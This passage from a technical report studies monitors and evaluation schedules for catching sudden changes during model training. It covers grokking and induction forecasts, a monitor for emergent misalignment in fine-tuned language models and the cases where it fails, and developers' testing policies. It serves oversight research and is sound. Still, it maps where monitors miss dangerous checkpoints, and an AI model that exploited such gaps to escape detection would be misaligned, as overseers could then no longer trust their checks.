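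The total weight norm ranked those 22 runs almost perfectly, at 0.98. Wang and colleagues then set an alarm threshold for it on one group of seeds, aiming for a false-alarm rate of 50 percent, but the alarm never went off when they applied the threshold to new runs. The norm probably ranks well because weight decay largely determines both the norm and whether a network generalizes within 6,000 steps, and the team already knows the weight decay.

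Karlov and Kravatskiy (2026), in *What Can a Time Series of Loss, Weight Norm, or Neuron Activation*, found the same mismatch with more events when they tried to predict sudden spikes in the training loss of transformers learning modular addition. They chose thresholds for 21 signals on one set of runs, then tested the signals with those thresholds fixed on new runs containing 23 spikes. A signal based on attention had an AUROC of 0.911 and caught 15 spikes. One based on the gradient norm had an AUROC of 0.726 but caught 20, with more false alarms (2.4 per 10,000 scored updates instead of 1.6).

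A monitor that ranks and classifies checkpoints well may still give no warning. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (Nghiem, Ho and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor for language models with 7 to 9 billion weights. It measures how far a model's internal activity has moved along seven directions associated with traits such as honesty and power-seeking, and uses this to predict how often the model will give misaligned answers. A checkpoint counted as dangerous if more than 6 percent of its answers were misaligned. On training data it had not seen, the monitor had an AUROC of 0.989, missed 4 of 217 dangerous checkpoints and wrongly flagged 5 of 251 safe ones.

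In the 24 runs that became dangerous, the monitor's first alarm came before the model crossed the 6 percent line in four runs, at the same checkpoint in 16, and later in four, so the median lead was zero. The monitor is still useful because reading the model's activity on 115 prompts takes much less work than sampling and grading its answers. A team could use it to decide which checkpoints to test properly, but shouldn't count on having time to react before the behavior appears.

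Changing the training in response to an alarm is also risky. When Wang and colleagues halved the learning rate after their alarm went off, one of ten networks failed to generalize, while none failed when they halved it at a fixed or random step. One failure in ten is weak evidence of harm, but the alarm-triggered change produced no reliable speedup either.

### Howe's precursor and the trap language

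Howe tested a forecast of induction, the ability to continue a repeated sequence. A model with this ability that has read "Anna Kovacs" predicts "Kovacs" the next time "Anna" appears. Transformers do this with attention heads, components that bring information from earlier positions in the text to the current one. A previous-token head in an early layer labels each word with the word before it, so "Kovacs" gets the label "came after Anna". When "Anna" appears again, an induction head in a later layer finds the word with that label and copies it. The previous-token head is a precursor that has to form first because the induction head needs its labels.

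In Howe's 30 otherwise identical models, induction appeared between steps 5,650 and 7,400. Howe raised an alarm when a score for the previous-token head reached 0.10. This internal measurement typically gave 975 steps of warning, compared with 50 from the training loss. In individual runs, the warning ranged from 825 to 1,125 steps. From the settings alone, a team could have predicted the start of induction only to within that 1,750-step range. After the alarm, Howe could narrow the range to 300 steps, and induction appeared within it in all 15 runs held back to check the prediction.

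Howe also trained 15 negative runs. Ten used the same artificial language without any repeated sequences, so nothing in the data would train the models to copy. Five used single-layer models, which cannot form an induction head of this kind. The monitor raised no alarm in any of the 15 runs. In the ten without repetition, the previous-token score never exceeded 0.061.

The result was clear, but the test was easy because a previous-token head helps only with copying in that language. Removing the repetition therefore removed the precursor along with the ability, although Howe had expected the head to form anyway. In real text, keeping track of the previous word also helps a model with many other things.

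Howe therefore built a "trap" language in which the previous word helps predict the next one whether or not anything repeats. The first two versions failed. In one, the pattern was too hard to learn, so the previous-token head still had no use. In the other, there was so much else to learn that induction did not appear before training ended. With the third version, Howe trained ten models that could not learn induction. The rule raised a false alarm in all ten, because the previous-token score crossed the threshold between steps 650 and 4,400.

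A combined rule fixed this by raising an alarm only if the previous-token score and an early rise in the copying score both pass their thresholds at the same evaluation. Neither score works alone, because the copying score also gave brief false alarms in two of ten runs. The combined rule gave no false alarms in the ten trap runs or in the ten earlier runs without repetition. In ten trap-language models that did learn induction, its median lead was 1,900 steps. Howe wrote down the rule before training these models, so Howe did not adjust it to fit their results.

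Public checkpoints of larger models support the order of events but not the timing. Howe examined seven series of checkpoints from three families of open models (Pythia, OLMo and OLMo-2), and the previous-token head appeared before induction in all of them. In OLMo-2, the head was present and induction still absent after 1 billion training tokens, but the next public checkpoint was at 21 billion. Each series is also a single run, so it can't show whether an earlier head means earlier induction in otherwise identical models.

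### What zero false alarms in 33 runs allows

Over the whole project, the combined rule and its simpler counterpart (where that was enough) raised no false alarms in 33 negative runs. This doesn't mean that the false-alarm rate is zero. If the true rate were 5 percent, a team would still have an 18 percent chance of seeing 33 quiet runs, because 0.95³³ ≈ 0.18. The usual upper limit is the rate at which such a lucky streak would have only a 5 percent chance:

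(1 − p)³³ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/33) ≈ 0.087

So the data are compatible with a false alarm in up to about 9 percent of runs. Dividing 3 by the number of quiet runs gives nearly the same figure and is easier to remember.

| Negative runs, none with an alarm | 95 percent upper limit on the false-alarm rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26 percent |
| 15 | 18 percent |
| 33 | 9 percent |
| 59 | 5 percent |
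| 299 | 1 percent |

The limit applies only to runs like the ones in the test. After the first 15 negative runs, the simple previous-token rule had an upper limit of 18 percent, but it then failed in every trap run. More runs of the same easy kind would have lowered the limit without revealing the problem. For a team training on something like the trap language, the relevant evidence for the combined rule is ten quiet runs, which are consistent with a rate of up to 26 percent.

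This calculation counts runs rather than checkpoints, because neighboring checkpoints in a run resemble each other. Nghiem and colleagues scored 251 safe checkpoints, but only 12 of their main test runs stayed safe throughout. The monitor raised no alarms in those 12 runs, which is still consistent with a false-alarm rate of up to 22 percent per run. All five wrongly flagged checkpoints came from runs that later became dangerous, so those flags could also count as early warnings.

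### When the signals improve as the model gets worse

Kakati studied encoders trained without labels. An encoder is a network that turns an image into an internal representation. The images came from a simulator controlled by three known quantities, two describing the shape of a pattern and one describing its energy. At each checkpoint, Kakati froze the encoder and measured how accurately a linear formula could recover the three quantities from the representation. This measure, called "readability", is 1 when the recovery is perfect.

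In nine of ten standard runs, readability rose and then dropped sharply without fully recovering. Across all the runs that declined, typical readability fell from a peak of 0.97 to 0.77 at the end. Kakati counted a run as a decline if it finished at least 0.07 below its peak, and dated the onset to the first checkpoint after the peak by which a fifth of the drop had happened.

A developer working with ordinary photographs would lack this measurement and have to rely on the training loss and on statistics of the representation. Kakati tracked 11 of these signals. Most kept improving through the decline, and at every checkpoint after the onset, runs that declined scored better on eight of them than runs that did not. One reason is that several signals measure how evenly the representation spreads over its available directions, and it can spread more evenly while losing information about the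 image.

Kakati ran CUSUM, EWMA and Page–Hinkley on every signal. To set the thresholds, Kakati trained four control runs for each of two network designs on a different distribution of shapes, for which no run had declined. The threshold was 1.1 times the highest value the alarm statistic reached in any control run. An alarm counted as timely if it came within ten epochs before or after the onset.

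The best combinations of signal, alarm method and way of setting the threshold caught 9 of 26 declines on time. One of them raised false alarms in two of the 13 runs without a decline, and others did so in five to seven. The training loss caught four declines. Checkpoints came every ten epochs, so the window for a timely alarm usually held three of them. A single alarm at a randomly chosen checkpoint would fall in that window about one time in nine in a 300-epoch run and one time in four in a 150-epoch run, so catching four of 26 is no better than chance. Even nine overstates how well the monitors worked, because Kakati picked the best results afterward from well over 100 combinations.

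Four control runs are very few for setting a threshold. If a new run behaves like the controls, it has a one in five chance of producing the highest value of the five, so a threshold at the controls' maximum gives a false-alarm rate of about 20 percent. The factor of 1.1 lowers this somewhat. A team that wants a 5 percent rate from this method needs 19 controls. The new runs also did not behave just like the controls, because the images came from a different distribution.

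Kakati also changed how the alarms handled gradual improvement. At first, the alarms compared each run with its own average and spread from epochs 30 to 60, but seven of the 26 declines began during those epochs. Kakati then compared each run's changes with the typical change in the control runs at the same epoch. This removed many false alarms for one signal, but no signal detected more than nine declines under either method.

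One measure worked, a version of LiDAR that Kakati built by mistake. LiDAR is a published statistic that measures how evenly the differences between groups of images spread over the representation's directions. Normally, the images in a group share all the properties that training treats as important, but the images in Kakati's groups had the same energy and different shapes. The groups differed mainly in energy, so the statistic responded strongly when energy became harder to read. With this version, CUSUM and EWMA caught 23 to 25 of the 26 declines on time, compared with at most one using ordinary groups, and raised at most one false alarm in the 13 other runs.

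A further check supports this explanation. Kakati added noise to the representations of encoders that had not declined. Noise in the direction that encodes energy set off the alarm in 12 to 14 of 21 runs, but noise in the direction that encodes shape never did.

The successful version can't serve as a general monitor. To build the groups, Kakati had to know which quantities generate the images and change one while holding the other fixed. Nobody has a complete list of those quantities for natural images or can vary them one at a time. A developer who could isolate and vary the property of interest in this way could usually test that property directly.

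These results show that a correctly built alarm is of little use if the signal barely reacts to the change. They come from one image generator, small encoders and a simplified training recipe, and Kakati tried only three alarm methods, so they don't show that such declines are common or that no method could detect them.

### Changes to the training recipe

A monitor that passes its test may fail after a change to the model, the data or the training settings. Howe checked for this with blind tests, fixing the whole rule in a public record before each one. The rule included a forecast that induction would appear 825 to 1,125 steps after the alarm. This forecast was right in all ten runs with a wider network and less repetition in the text, and in nine of ten with a newly generated language.

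Howe then looked for the reason the fixed interval had worked so well, and found settings where it failed. Halving the learning rate made the gap between alarm and induction 2.27 times as long, and halving the batch size made it 2.35 times as long. The interval had worked in the two blind tests because the new models happened to learn at about the same pace as the originals.

A proportion held up better. Across 80 runs, the alarm came after a median of 0.843 of the total time to induction, with a range from 0.739 to 0.898. Dividing 1 by 0.843 gives a simple forecast:

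step at which induction appears ≈ 1.19 × step of the alarm

An alarm predicts induction at about 1.19 times the alarm step, so an alarm at step 5,000 predicts it near step 5,950, and an alarm at step 50,000 predicts it near step 59,500. Howe set a range of 1.11 to 1.36 times the alarm step and tested it at a new learning rate. Induction fell within that range in all five runs.

That range was wide enough to contain all 80 earlier runs, so five successes give only moderate support. The fraction also looks steadier than the warning time it implies. Any signal that comes fairly close to an event will fall at a high fraction of the total time, and a small change in that fraction makes a large difference to the time remaining. For an alarm at step 5,000, the fractions in Howe's runs imply about 570 to 1,770 more steps. Howe has no established explanation for the fraction's value, which might differ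 for another ability or kind of network.

Reducing false alarms can make a monitor more fragile. In Howe's 466 grokking runs, a forecaster that combined several measurements warned a median of 10,400 steps ahead on networks learning handwritten digits, with no false alarms in runs that could not generalize. But it failed under the same intervention on the weight norm where the simpler forecast had failed, because the intervention disrupted the measurements that had suppressed false alarms. A probe of the network's internal representation kept working, but it was more prone to false alarms on runs that resembled real transitions. Combining the probe with limits on the weight norm taken from earlier research, rather than fitted to these runs, still warned a median of 12,400 steps ahead and missed no transitions.

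The combination does not work on every task. On the arithmetic tasks, no forecaster Howe tried could keep false alarms below 5 percent, because some runs that never generalized showed more signs of progress than the successful runs did before their transitions.

The misalignment monitor also worked less well under conditions it had not been calibrated for. Nghiem and colleagues had calibrated it on runs that trained small add-ons to each model. When they trained all the weights instead, its AUROC was still 0.92 to 0.93, but at the old threshold it missed about 22 percent of dangerous checkpoints. The main version missed all the dangerous checkpoints when applied without adjustment to a 14-billion-weight Qwen model, and 16 percent after recalibration on that model's own runs. Even recalibration did not make the monitor reliable for models that were already misaligned when fine-tuning began.

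### A test procedure

Suppose a company fine-tunes a language model on new customer-support conversations every few weeks and wants an alarm if the model starts giving harmful advice on other subjects. It could test a monitor as follows.

1. Write down the event and the deadline for an alarm. The company might define the event as harmful answers exceeding 5 percent at two checkpoints in a row, and count an alarm as timely only if it comes before the first of them.

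2. Train runs with and without the change. For the negative runs, Nghiem and colleagues offer a good model. They took prompts about extreme sports and paired each dangerous answer with a safe one, then fine-tuned on one set or the other. In one model, the safe training moved the monitored activity 72 percent as far as the dangerous training did, so this was a much harder test than training on unrelated harmless data. The monitor still flagged under 1 percent of the checkpoints from the safe runs. The company should also vary when the change happens. When Karlov and Kravatskiy made their changes at a fixed step, one of their rules caught 27 of 28 with no false alarms, but once they varied the step, it missed changes and raised alarms in undisturbed runs.

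3. Choose the signal and the threshold on some of these runs, then freeze both. Howe requires at least five negative runs in each part of the data, after an attempt with only one produced a meaningless threshold. Five is a bare minimum, given that 19 controls are needed for a 5 percent false-alarm rate with the simplest method.

4. Score the frozen monitor once on fresh runs, and report every catch, miss, late alarm and false alarm. Karlov and Kravatskiy had limited each rule to 2 false alarms per 10,000 updates while choosing thresholds, and 18 of their 21 rules exceeded that limit on the new runs. If the company adjusts the monitor after seeing the results, it needs another set of fresh runs.

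5. Repeat the test after changing the base model, the training method, the learning rate, the batch size or the kind of data. A smaller test may be enough to find out whether the old threshold still works, but a good ranking score on the new runs does not settle it.

Testing a monitor this way is practical for short fine-tuning runs. The company would train about 100 models: 19 negative runs to set the threshold, 59 fresh ones to support a claim that the false-alarm rate is below 5 percent, and 20 or so runs with the change. Kakati's standard runs took three to seven hours each on a single graphics processor, so 100 would take 300 to 700 hours.

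A developer may pretrain a large model only once, which leaves no negative runs of the same size for testing the monitor. Howe suggests building a library of runs with a particular ability blocked. This is possible in principle at any scale, but expensive for the largest models. A developer can test the monitor on smaller models first and drop it if it fails. If it passes, its false-alarm rate on the large run is still unknown, so the developer should use its alarms to decide where to test the model's behavior directly.

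## Scheduling light and full evaluations

An alarm can show a team where to look, but a release decision still depends on direct tests, which cost money and take time. A light evaluation, such as an automated set of questions, might cost a few thousand dollars and finish within an hour. A full evaluation, with expert testers and long practical tasks, can cost a hundred times as much and take days. A team can use simple arithmetic to decide how far apart to space them. AI companies have mostly scheduled evaluations by other measures, some of which can stop advancing during long stretches of unchanged training, when delayed generalization happens.

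### The best fixed interval

Suppose a team runs a full evaluation every T days at a cost of k, so testing costs k/T a day. Changes arrive at random at a rate of r per day, and each day that a change goes undetected does harm worth c. A change may come at any point between two tests, so on average it goes undetected for half the interval. The total cost per day is then:

k/T + rcT/2

A longer interval reduces the first term and increases the second. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, which gives the best interval:

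T = √(2k / (rc))

If a test costs $200,000 (k), changes occur once every 50 days on average (r = 0.02), and an undetected change costs $1 million a day (c), the best interval between tests is √20 days, or about 4.5. Testing and undetected changes then each cost about $44,700 a day, for a total of about $89,400.

Because of the square root, a wrong estimate raises the total cost fairly little. If the true rate of change is four times the team's guess, the interval is twice as long as it should be, but the total cost is only 25 percent above the minimum. If the guess is wrong by a factor of ten, the cost is 74 percent above the minimum. The team needs to estimate r, c and k to within a factor of a few, and more precision is hardly worth the effort.

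When the team is very unsure of the rate, it should use the average of the plausible values rather than the middle one. If r is equally likely to be 0.002 or 0.2, the average is 0.101 and the best interval is two days. The middle value on a logarithmic scale is 0.02, which would give 4.5 days again. The shorter interval is right because the expected harm from undetected changes is proportional to r, so the high value contributes far more to it than the low one.

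The harm per day depends mainly on who is using the model. With k and r unchanged and invented figures for the harm, the interval between evaluations shrinks as access widens.

| Who can use the current checkpoint | Harm per undetected day | Best interval |
|---|---|---|
| The training team only | $10,000 | About 45 days |
| Staff, in their everyday tools | $100,000 | 14 days |
| The public | $1 million | 4.5 days |

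The 45 days is a rough figure because the formula assumes an interval much shorter than the average time between changes. Event triggers are rules for running a test when something specific happens, such as the start of a new training stage or the opening of the model to more people. The best argument for them is that a calendar drawn up before either event will be out of date afterward, since wider access immediately raises c and a new training stage probably raises r.

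How long the test takes matters more than fine-tuning the interval between tests. If results arrive five days after the team saves a checkpoint, every change does five more days of harm, which adds $100,000 a day in the example. That is more than the total cost of the best schedule, so making the test faster would help more than running it more often. The team can also avoid most of this harm by keeping users on the last tested checkpoint until the results arrive.

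The other is that a test may miss the change. If each test independently catches it with probability p, the average wait grows from T/2 to T × (1/p − 1/2). If p is 1/2, the average wait is 1.5 intervals, and the best interval falls to 2.6 days. A test that doesn't measure the behavior that changed will miss the change however often it is run.

The formula also assumes a change is equally likely on any day. A team with a forecast can do better by testing more often when a change is more likely, with test frequency proportional to the square root of the probability of a change per step. Suppose a small network memorized its data at step 10,000, and the change is predicted to follow 20,000 steps later, to within a factor of two. The likely period then runs from step 20,000 to step 50,000. If the team thinks a change is ten times as likely per step inside that period as outside it, it should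 test about three times as often there. No comparable forecast exists for large language models.

### Spacing by a constant factor of compute

Many developers have scheduled tests by training compute instead of days. Under a fourfold rule, the team tests each time training compute reaches four times its level at the last test. This rule is based on scaling laws, which show that a language model's loss tends to fall by a similar proportion each time its training compute doubles. Each fourfold increase should therefore bring roughly the same amount of progress.

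If a team tests a model each time compute grows by a fixed factor, the number of tests grows only with the logarithm of compute. With a factor of 4, a 256-fold increase needs four tests, since 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 256. However, a change that occurs just after one test stays hidden until compute has grown about fourfold. With a factor of 1.25, the team would find the change by the time compute had grown about 1.25-fold, but would need 25 tests over the same 256-fold increase.

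The last column of the next table shows how each rule would apply to a 120-day run at constant speed, with the last test on the final day.

| Factor between tests | Tests over a 256-fold increase | Cost at $200,000 each | Last gap between tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | $0.8 million | 90 days |
| 2 | 8 | $1.6 million | 60 days |
| 1.25 | 25 | $5 million | 24 days |

Under the fourfold rule, the last test before the end falls on day 30, so the model trains for the remaining three quarters of the run without one. The 1.25 rule requires about as many tests as testing every 4.5 days, which would take 27, but it schedules 18 of its tests in the first 30 days. Testing that often so early is a poor use of money if nobody outside the training team uses the model until month four.

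Spacing tests by a constant factor suits a team that has no idea whether a change will come after thousands of steps or a million. In the original division experiment, held-out accuracy began to rise around step 100,000. Starting from step 1,000 and multiplying by four each time would have put tests at steps 4,000, 16,000, 64,000, 256,000 and 1,024,000. The rise would have been under way at the fourth test and complete by the fifth. Testing every 4,000 steps would have detected the start of the rise sooner, but would have required about 250 tests over the same run.

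A team can test again when compute has grown by a set multiple since the last test or a set number of days has passed, whichever comes first. The compute rule provides tests early on, when progress is fast, and the time limit shortens the long gaps at the end.

### Testing more often as evidence grows

A fixed schedule ignores test results. If the last five scores were well below the alarm level, the team could reasonably skip the next few tests, but if scores have been rising, it should skip none. *Data-Efficient Quickest Change Detection in Minimax Settings* (Banerjee and Veeravalli, 2013) gives an exact rule for this, a version of CUSUM that takes fewer measurements while no change seems to be happening.

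Instead of resetting the sum W at zero, this version lets it fall below zero and uses the shortfall to decide how long to wait. At each slot where the team could test:

- If W is zero or more, run the test and add its evidence: W(new) = W(old) + ℓ(x)
- If W is below zero, skip the test and add a small fixed amount: W(new) = min(0, W(old) + μ)

The alarm goes off when W passes the usual threshold. For example, the 400-item test described earlier looks for a rise from 50 to 52.5 percent. If W starts at zero and μ = 0.125, a score of 49 percent adds −0.9 to W, and the monitor skips the next eight slots while W climbs back to zero. A score of 51 percent adds only −0.1, so the monitor skips one slot. A score of 53.5 percent makes W positive, so the monitor tests again at the next slot.

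The choice of μ determines how many tests the team skips. Before the change, each test lowers W by 0.5 on average and each skipped slot raises it by μ. These movements balance over time, so the team tests in about μ / (μ + 0.5) of the slots, or one in five here.

If the skipped slots are left out, the scores the monitor collects form an ordinary CUSUM, because each skip ends with W at exactly zero. So the rule needs as many tests as an ordinary CUSUM to detect a change, about 14 with a threshold of 6.9, and false alarms are no more frequent per test. The only loss is the time spent skipping, which by a rough calculation adds about ten slots in the example and brings the delay to about 24. A team that tested at every fifth slot would do the same amount of testing before the change, but would take about 70 slots to detect it.

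Banerjee and Veeravalli proved that if W has a lower limit, the extra delay stays below a fixed amount however high the team sets the threshold. In the example, a lower limit of −1 would cap the longest skip at eight slots and raise the share of slots with a test to about a quarter.

Like ordinary CUSUM, the rule needs fresh test items each time. It saves little when a test takes almost no time or compute, and fits best with tests that take a moderate amount, such as a set of practical computer tasks that runs for half a day. If the team keeps the checkpoints from the skipped slots, it can test them after an alarm to find when the change happened. With 16 saved checkpoints since the last clean test, four more tests are enough to locate a lasting change, because each one halves the range.

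### Anthropic's move from compute multiples to reports

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) promised to test its models for dangerous capabilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute, including during training. Effective compute is the amount of compute that would have produced the same model without improvements in training methods. Anthropic added that higher levels of risk might call for testing at every doubling. It also promised to test every three months to catch gains from fine-tuning and better tools.

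The fourfold interval came with a sixfold safety buffer, so the tests should give a warning when a model would still need six times its current effective compute to reach the level of concern. Suppose a model reaches the warning level just after a test. By the next test it will have four times as much effective compute, which must still grow by half to reach the level of concern. If the next test falls on day 40 of a run at constant speed, the team has until day 60 to get the results and act on them. Anthropic committed to pausing training if a test gave a warning before the required security measures were ready.

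This scheme works if capabilities grow smoothly. A sudden change could take a model past both the warning level and the level of concern between two tests, even if the planned buffer was large. A year later, Anthropic reviewed its own record and found that its evaluations in one area had not been designed to establish the sixfold buffer. Its policy page (Anthropic, 2026) explains that existing methods could not predict the buffer with confidence, so the company had relied on observation and rough predictions. It considered this a minimal risk while capabilities improved smoothly with scale. More recently, Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists a sudden change in capabilities or propensities as a limitation of its assessment of misaligned models.

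Other developers chose different multiples. OpenAI's draft Preparedness Framework of December 2023 called for evaluations at every doubling of effective compute. In its first Frontier Safety Framework, published in May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to evaluate models at every sixfold increase and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. In 2025 it replaced the multiple with an alert threshold, set low enough to give a warning if a model might reach a critical capability before the next round of tests, and it could test more often if progress sped up. Like Anthropic, Google DeepMind tied the interval between tests to the buffer, but it fixed neither in advance.

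Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) dropped the three-month interval after a year and introduced a preliminary assessment to decide whether a model needed comprehensive testing. A model needed it if automated tests in risky fields showed a fourfold gain in effective compute, or if six months of improvements in fine-tuning and other methods had accumulated. The official in charge of the policy could also order a test. Otherwise, no further testing was necessary.

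Anthropic finished its most recent evaluations three days after the three-month limit and said that the extra days had improved them. It also said that the three-month cycle pushed teams to test often at the expense of testing thoroughly and developing better methods. By the formula for imperfect tests, a thorough test every six months that catches 90 percent of changes leaves them undetected for 3.7 months on average. A rushed test every three months does equally well if it catches 58 percent, so the longer interval speeds up detection only if rushing makes the tests much worse. Anthropic thought the shortcomings it reported, such as leaving out some standard techniques for getting the best performance from a model, were unlikely to have hidden much. The case for six months therefore looks weak on detection time alone, although better methods would also benefit every later test.

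Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on July 8 and was still the newest version when Anthropic (2026) updated its policy page on December 2. The company now publishes a risk report every three to six months, whether or not it has released a new model. Each report covers the situation as of a date up to 30 days before publication.

Two events call for an extra analysis between reports. One is the public release of a model significantly more capable than any whose risks the company has already analyzed in public. The other is a finding that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than earlier models. In that case, the company has 30 days to publish the analysis.

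These deadlines are for publishing an analysis and don't determine when or how often Anthropic tests a model in training. The timing rules no longer mention a multiple of compute. The 30 days start when the company determines that a model is riskier, so an unnoticed change doesn't start them. If such a change happened just after one report's coverage date, the next report might not be due for almost seven months. The reports don't have to cover an undeployed checkpoint that is still in training, though Anthropic does test some of these checkpoints, as it did with the early snapshot of Claude Mythos Preview.

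### The EU's trigger points

The EU has the clearest official scheme in which light evaluations can trigger full ones. Developers of the most advanced models can sign a voluntary code of practice as a way to comply with the EU's AI Act. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of that code, signatories run "lighter-touch" evaluations, which can be automated, at trigger points throughout a model's life. A trigger point may be a date, an amount of training compute, a development stage, a widening of access, or an increase in the tools or computing power available to the finished model. If the results are worrying, the developer has to broaden or deepen its assessment or carry out a full one. Serious incidents and monitoring after release can also make this necessary.

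A full assessment is always necessary before the model goes on the market. Another is necessary if something seriously undermines the developer's reasons for considering the risks acceptable, such as further training that changes what the model can do or tends to do. If the developer makes such a change deliberately, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the changed model to customers. It can reuse any parts of the old assessment that still apply, which matters for a product updated as often as Composer. Fully assessing every new checkpoint of such a product would be impossible, so its developer needs a light test good enough to identify the updates that require a full assessment.

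Developers also update their report on their most capable models at least every six months. They can skip an update if the model's capabilities and tendencies have not changed, if they will release a more capable model within a month, or if the model qualifies as similarly safe to one already assessed. The first exemption is easy to justify for a frozen model that is used in the same way, but if the model is still training, a developer can't know that nothing has changed without testing it.

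Each developer picks its own trigger points and has to describe and justify them. This flexibility is reasonable because a sensible interval depends on costs and risks that differ between companies. But if a developer chose only development stages and changes in access as triggers, a three-month stage of constant training would contain none. Adding a trigger based on time or compute would prevent this with little extra effort.

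### OpenAI's automated tests and continuous monitoring

OpenAI began to rely more on light tests in April 2025 because it was improving its models more often, sometimes without a major new training run. Its *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes a growing set of automated evaluations that can keep up with this pace, along with "deep dives" by experts to check that the automated tests measure the right things.

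OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers compliance with California's and the EU's rules, requires automated evaluations before deployment. The company sets in advance the score that would suggest a model has reached a higher risk tier, then weighs other evidence, such as experts' attempts to misuse the model. Risk assessment "may take place throughout a model's lifecycle", including during development, so the framework permits tests in the middle of training but doesn't set an interval for them.

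In August 2026, OpenAI began supervising training much more closely after a security incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face and early signs that a coming model, Astra, might have critical hacking abilities. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to deploy, and held back its largest planned run while it studied smaller ones.

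The new monitoring starts with small detectors that read the model's internal activity at every token, or fragment of text, it produces. They pass anything suspicious to more expensive automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and reasoning. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot rule out a real problem within another 30 minutes. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing cost of the activity it covers.

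This system is meant to detect dangerous actions as they happen, rather than changes in a model's behavior between checkpoints, but the two tasks could share data. The system already produces a continuous count of flagged actions per thousand tasks, which a team could feed into CUSUM. The main difficulty is that training tasks change over time, so a rise in flags may reflect harder or riskier tasks. The detectors also cover only situations that come up in training, so they might miss a change in how the model responds to unfamiliar requests.

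### Which clocks keep running

Suppose a developer trains a model for three months with the same data, settings and small group of users, and test scores level off in the first week. If the model's generalization changed late in this period, some evaluation schedules would trigger a new evaluation and others would not.

| What prompts a test | Would it prompt one during these three months? |
|---|---|
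| A calendar interval | Yes, if the interval is shorter than the period |
| A multiple of raw compute | Yes, but at longer and longer gaps |
| A multiple of effective compute, estimated from test scores | Not while the scores stay flat |
| A new training stage, new tools or wider access | No |
| A serious incident | Only once the change has caused trouble |
| An alarm from a light evaluation | Yes, if it measures the behavior that changes |

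The third row is the least obvious. Under its 2023 policy, Anthropic tracked effective compute through measures of capability such as a model's loss on a test set. That makes sense for comparing models built with different methods, but a model whose test loss has stopped falling gains no effective compute by this measure, even if it trains for another month. If generalization were delayed, progress toward the next evaluation would stop for the whole delay and resume only when the visible scores moved. The 2024 version had the same weakness because it estimated effective compute from automated tests, and its six-month limit was the only automatic safeguard.

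There is little evidence that large models change in this way while every score developers watch stays flat. But a calendar limit costs so little compared with the training run that developers don't need strong evidence to justify one.

### A two-stage schedule

A light evaluation can run often enough to find most changes quickly, but it will miss some. The team therefore needs full evaluations to investigate alarms and to find changes the light evaluation can't detect.

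In the earlier example with k = $200,000, r = 0.02 and c = $1 million a day, the light evaluation has 1,600 fresh items, costs $2,000 and runs every six hours. The team feeds the scores into CUSUM with a threshold of 6.9, which detects a rise of 2.5 points in about 3.5 tests, or a little under a day. When CUSUM raises an alarm, the team stops the harm by moving all users back to the last checkpoint that passed a full evaluation, and immediately starts a new full evaluation.

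If the light evaluation misses a share q of all changes, only those are left for the scheduled full evaluations to find. The interval formula still applies, with qr in place of r:

T = √(2k / (qrc))

For q = 20 percent, the best interval between full evaluations is ten days.

| Share of changes that the light evaluation misses | Scheduled full evaluation every | Total cost per day |
|---|---|---|
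| 5 percent | 20 days | $49,000 |
| 20 percent | 10 days | $66,000 |
| 50 percent | 6.3 days | $83,000 |
| No light evaluation | 4.5 days | $89,000 |

The totals include light and full evaluations, the harm before detection, and one false alarm per 1,000 light evaluations, but not the inconvenience to users of going back to an older checkpoint. A light evaluation that misses few changes cuts the total almost in half, but one that misses half of them is barely worth running, even though it costs 1 percent as much as a full evaluation. A team would gain more from broadening such an evaluation than from repeating it more often.

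The miss rate is hard to measure. A light evaluation that caught all 20 changes in a set of practice runs could still have a true miss rate of up to 14 percent, by the same calculation that gave the upper limits on false-alarm rates. At 14 percent, the team should run a full evaluation every 12 days. It can also learn about the miss rate from the scheduled full evaluations, because each change they find without an earlier alarm is a miss. OpenAI's deep dives serve a similar purpose. Without scheduled full evaluations, the team would never find the changes its light evaluation can't detect.

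Suppose full evaluations are scheduled every ten days, and those on day 0 and day 10 find nothing unusual. The model changes on day 11, and the light scores begin to rise. On day 12 the monitor raises an alarm, the users go back to the day-10 checkpoint, and the team brings forward the full evaluation planned for day 20. If this evaluation confirms the change, the team has to decide what to do with the run and set a new baseline for the monitor. If it finds nothing, the team resets the sum to zero and plans the next full evaluation for day 22. A false alarm therefore wastes only part of the $200,000, because the early evaluation replaces the scheduled one.

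The team should write down in advance which alarms bring a full evaluation forward and who can overrule them. Otherwise the team will be tempted to explain away an alarm that arrives in a busy week. If false alarms are too frequent, the team can raise the threshold after recording the reason, but not while an alarm is unresolved.

When a forecasting monitor raises an alarm, the team should run the light evaluation more often and reserve people and computers for a full evaluation when the change is due. A full evaluation on the day of the alarm would test a model that has not changed yet, so a clean result would soon be out of date. In Howe's small models, the alarm came about 0.84 of the way to the change, so an alarm on day 42 would have meant preparing for the change around day 50. The full evaluation should start when the light evaluation's scores shift, or at the end of the forecast period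 if they don't.

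## Choosing when to stop and which checkpoint to release

When test results come in, a team has to decide whether to continue training and which saved checkpoint to release. These decisions are easier to make separately, because the team can release an earlier checkpoint whether or not it continues training.

### Early stopping and patience

Early stopping uses one rule to decide when to stop training and which checkpoint to release. In its simplest form, the developer checks the held-out error every few epochs, stops as soon as it rises, and keeps the checkpoint from just before the rise. *Early Stopping* (Prechelt, 1998) shows why this rule can stop training too soon. In one small network, the held-out error passed through 16 local minima before severe overfitting began around epoch 400, and it was lowest at epoch 205. Training until epoch 400 and keeping the checkpoint from epoch 205 would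 have taken about seven times as long as stopping after the first deep dip, near epoch 45, and would have lowered the error by 1.1 percent.

Developers therefore often set a patience limit. They stop after that many checks without a new best score and keep the best checkpoint so far. Some of Prechelt's rules similarly stop once the error has risen at several checks in a row. Prechelt compared 14 stopping rules over 1,296 runs. The slower rules lowered the error by about 4 percent on average and took about four times as long. Even the fastest rules did as well as any of the others in about 60 percent of runs.

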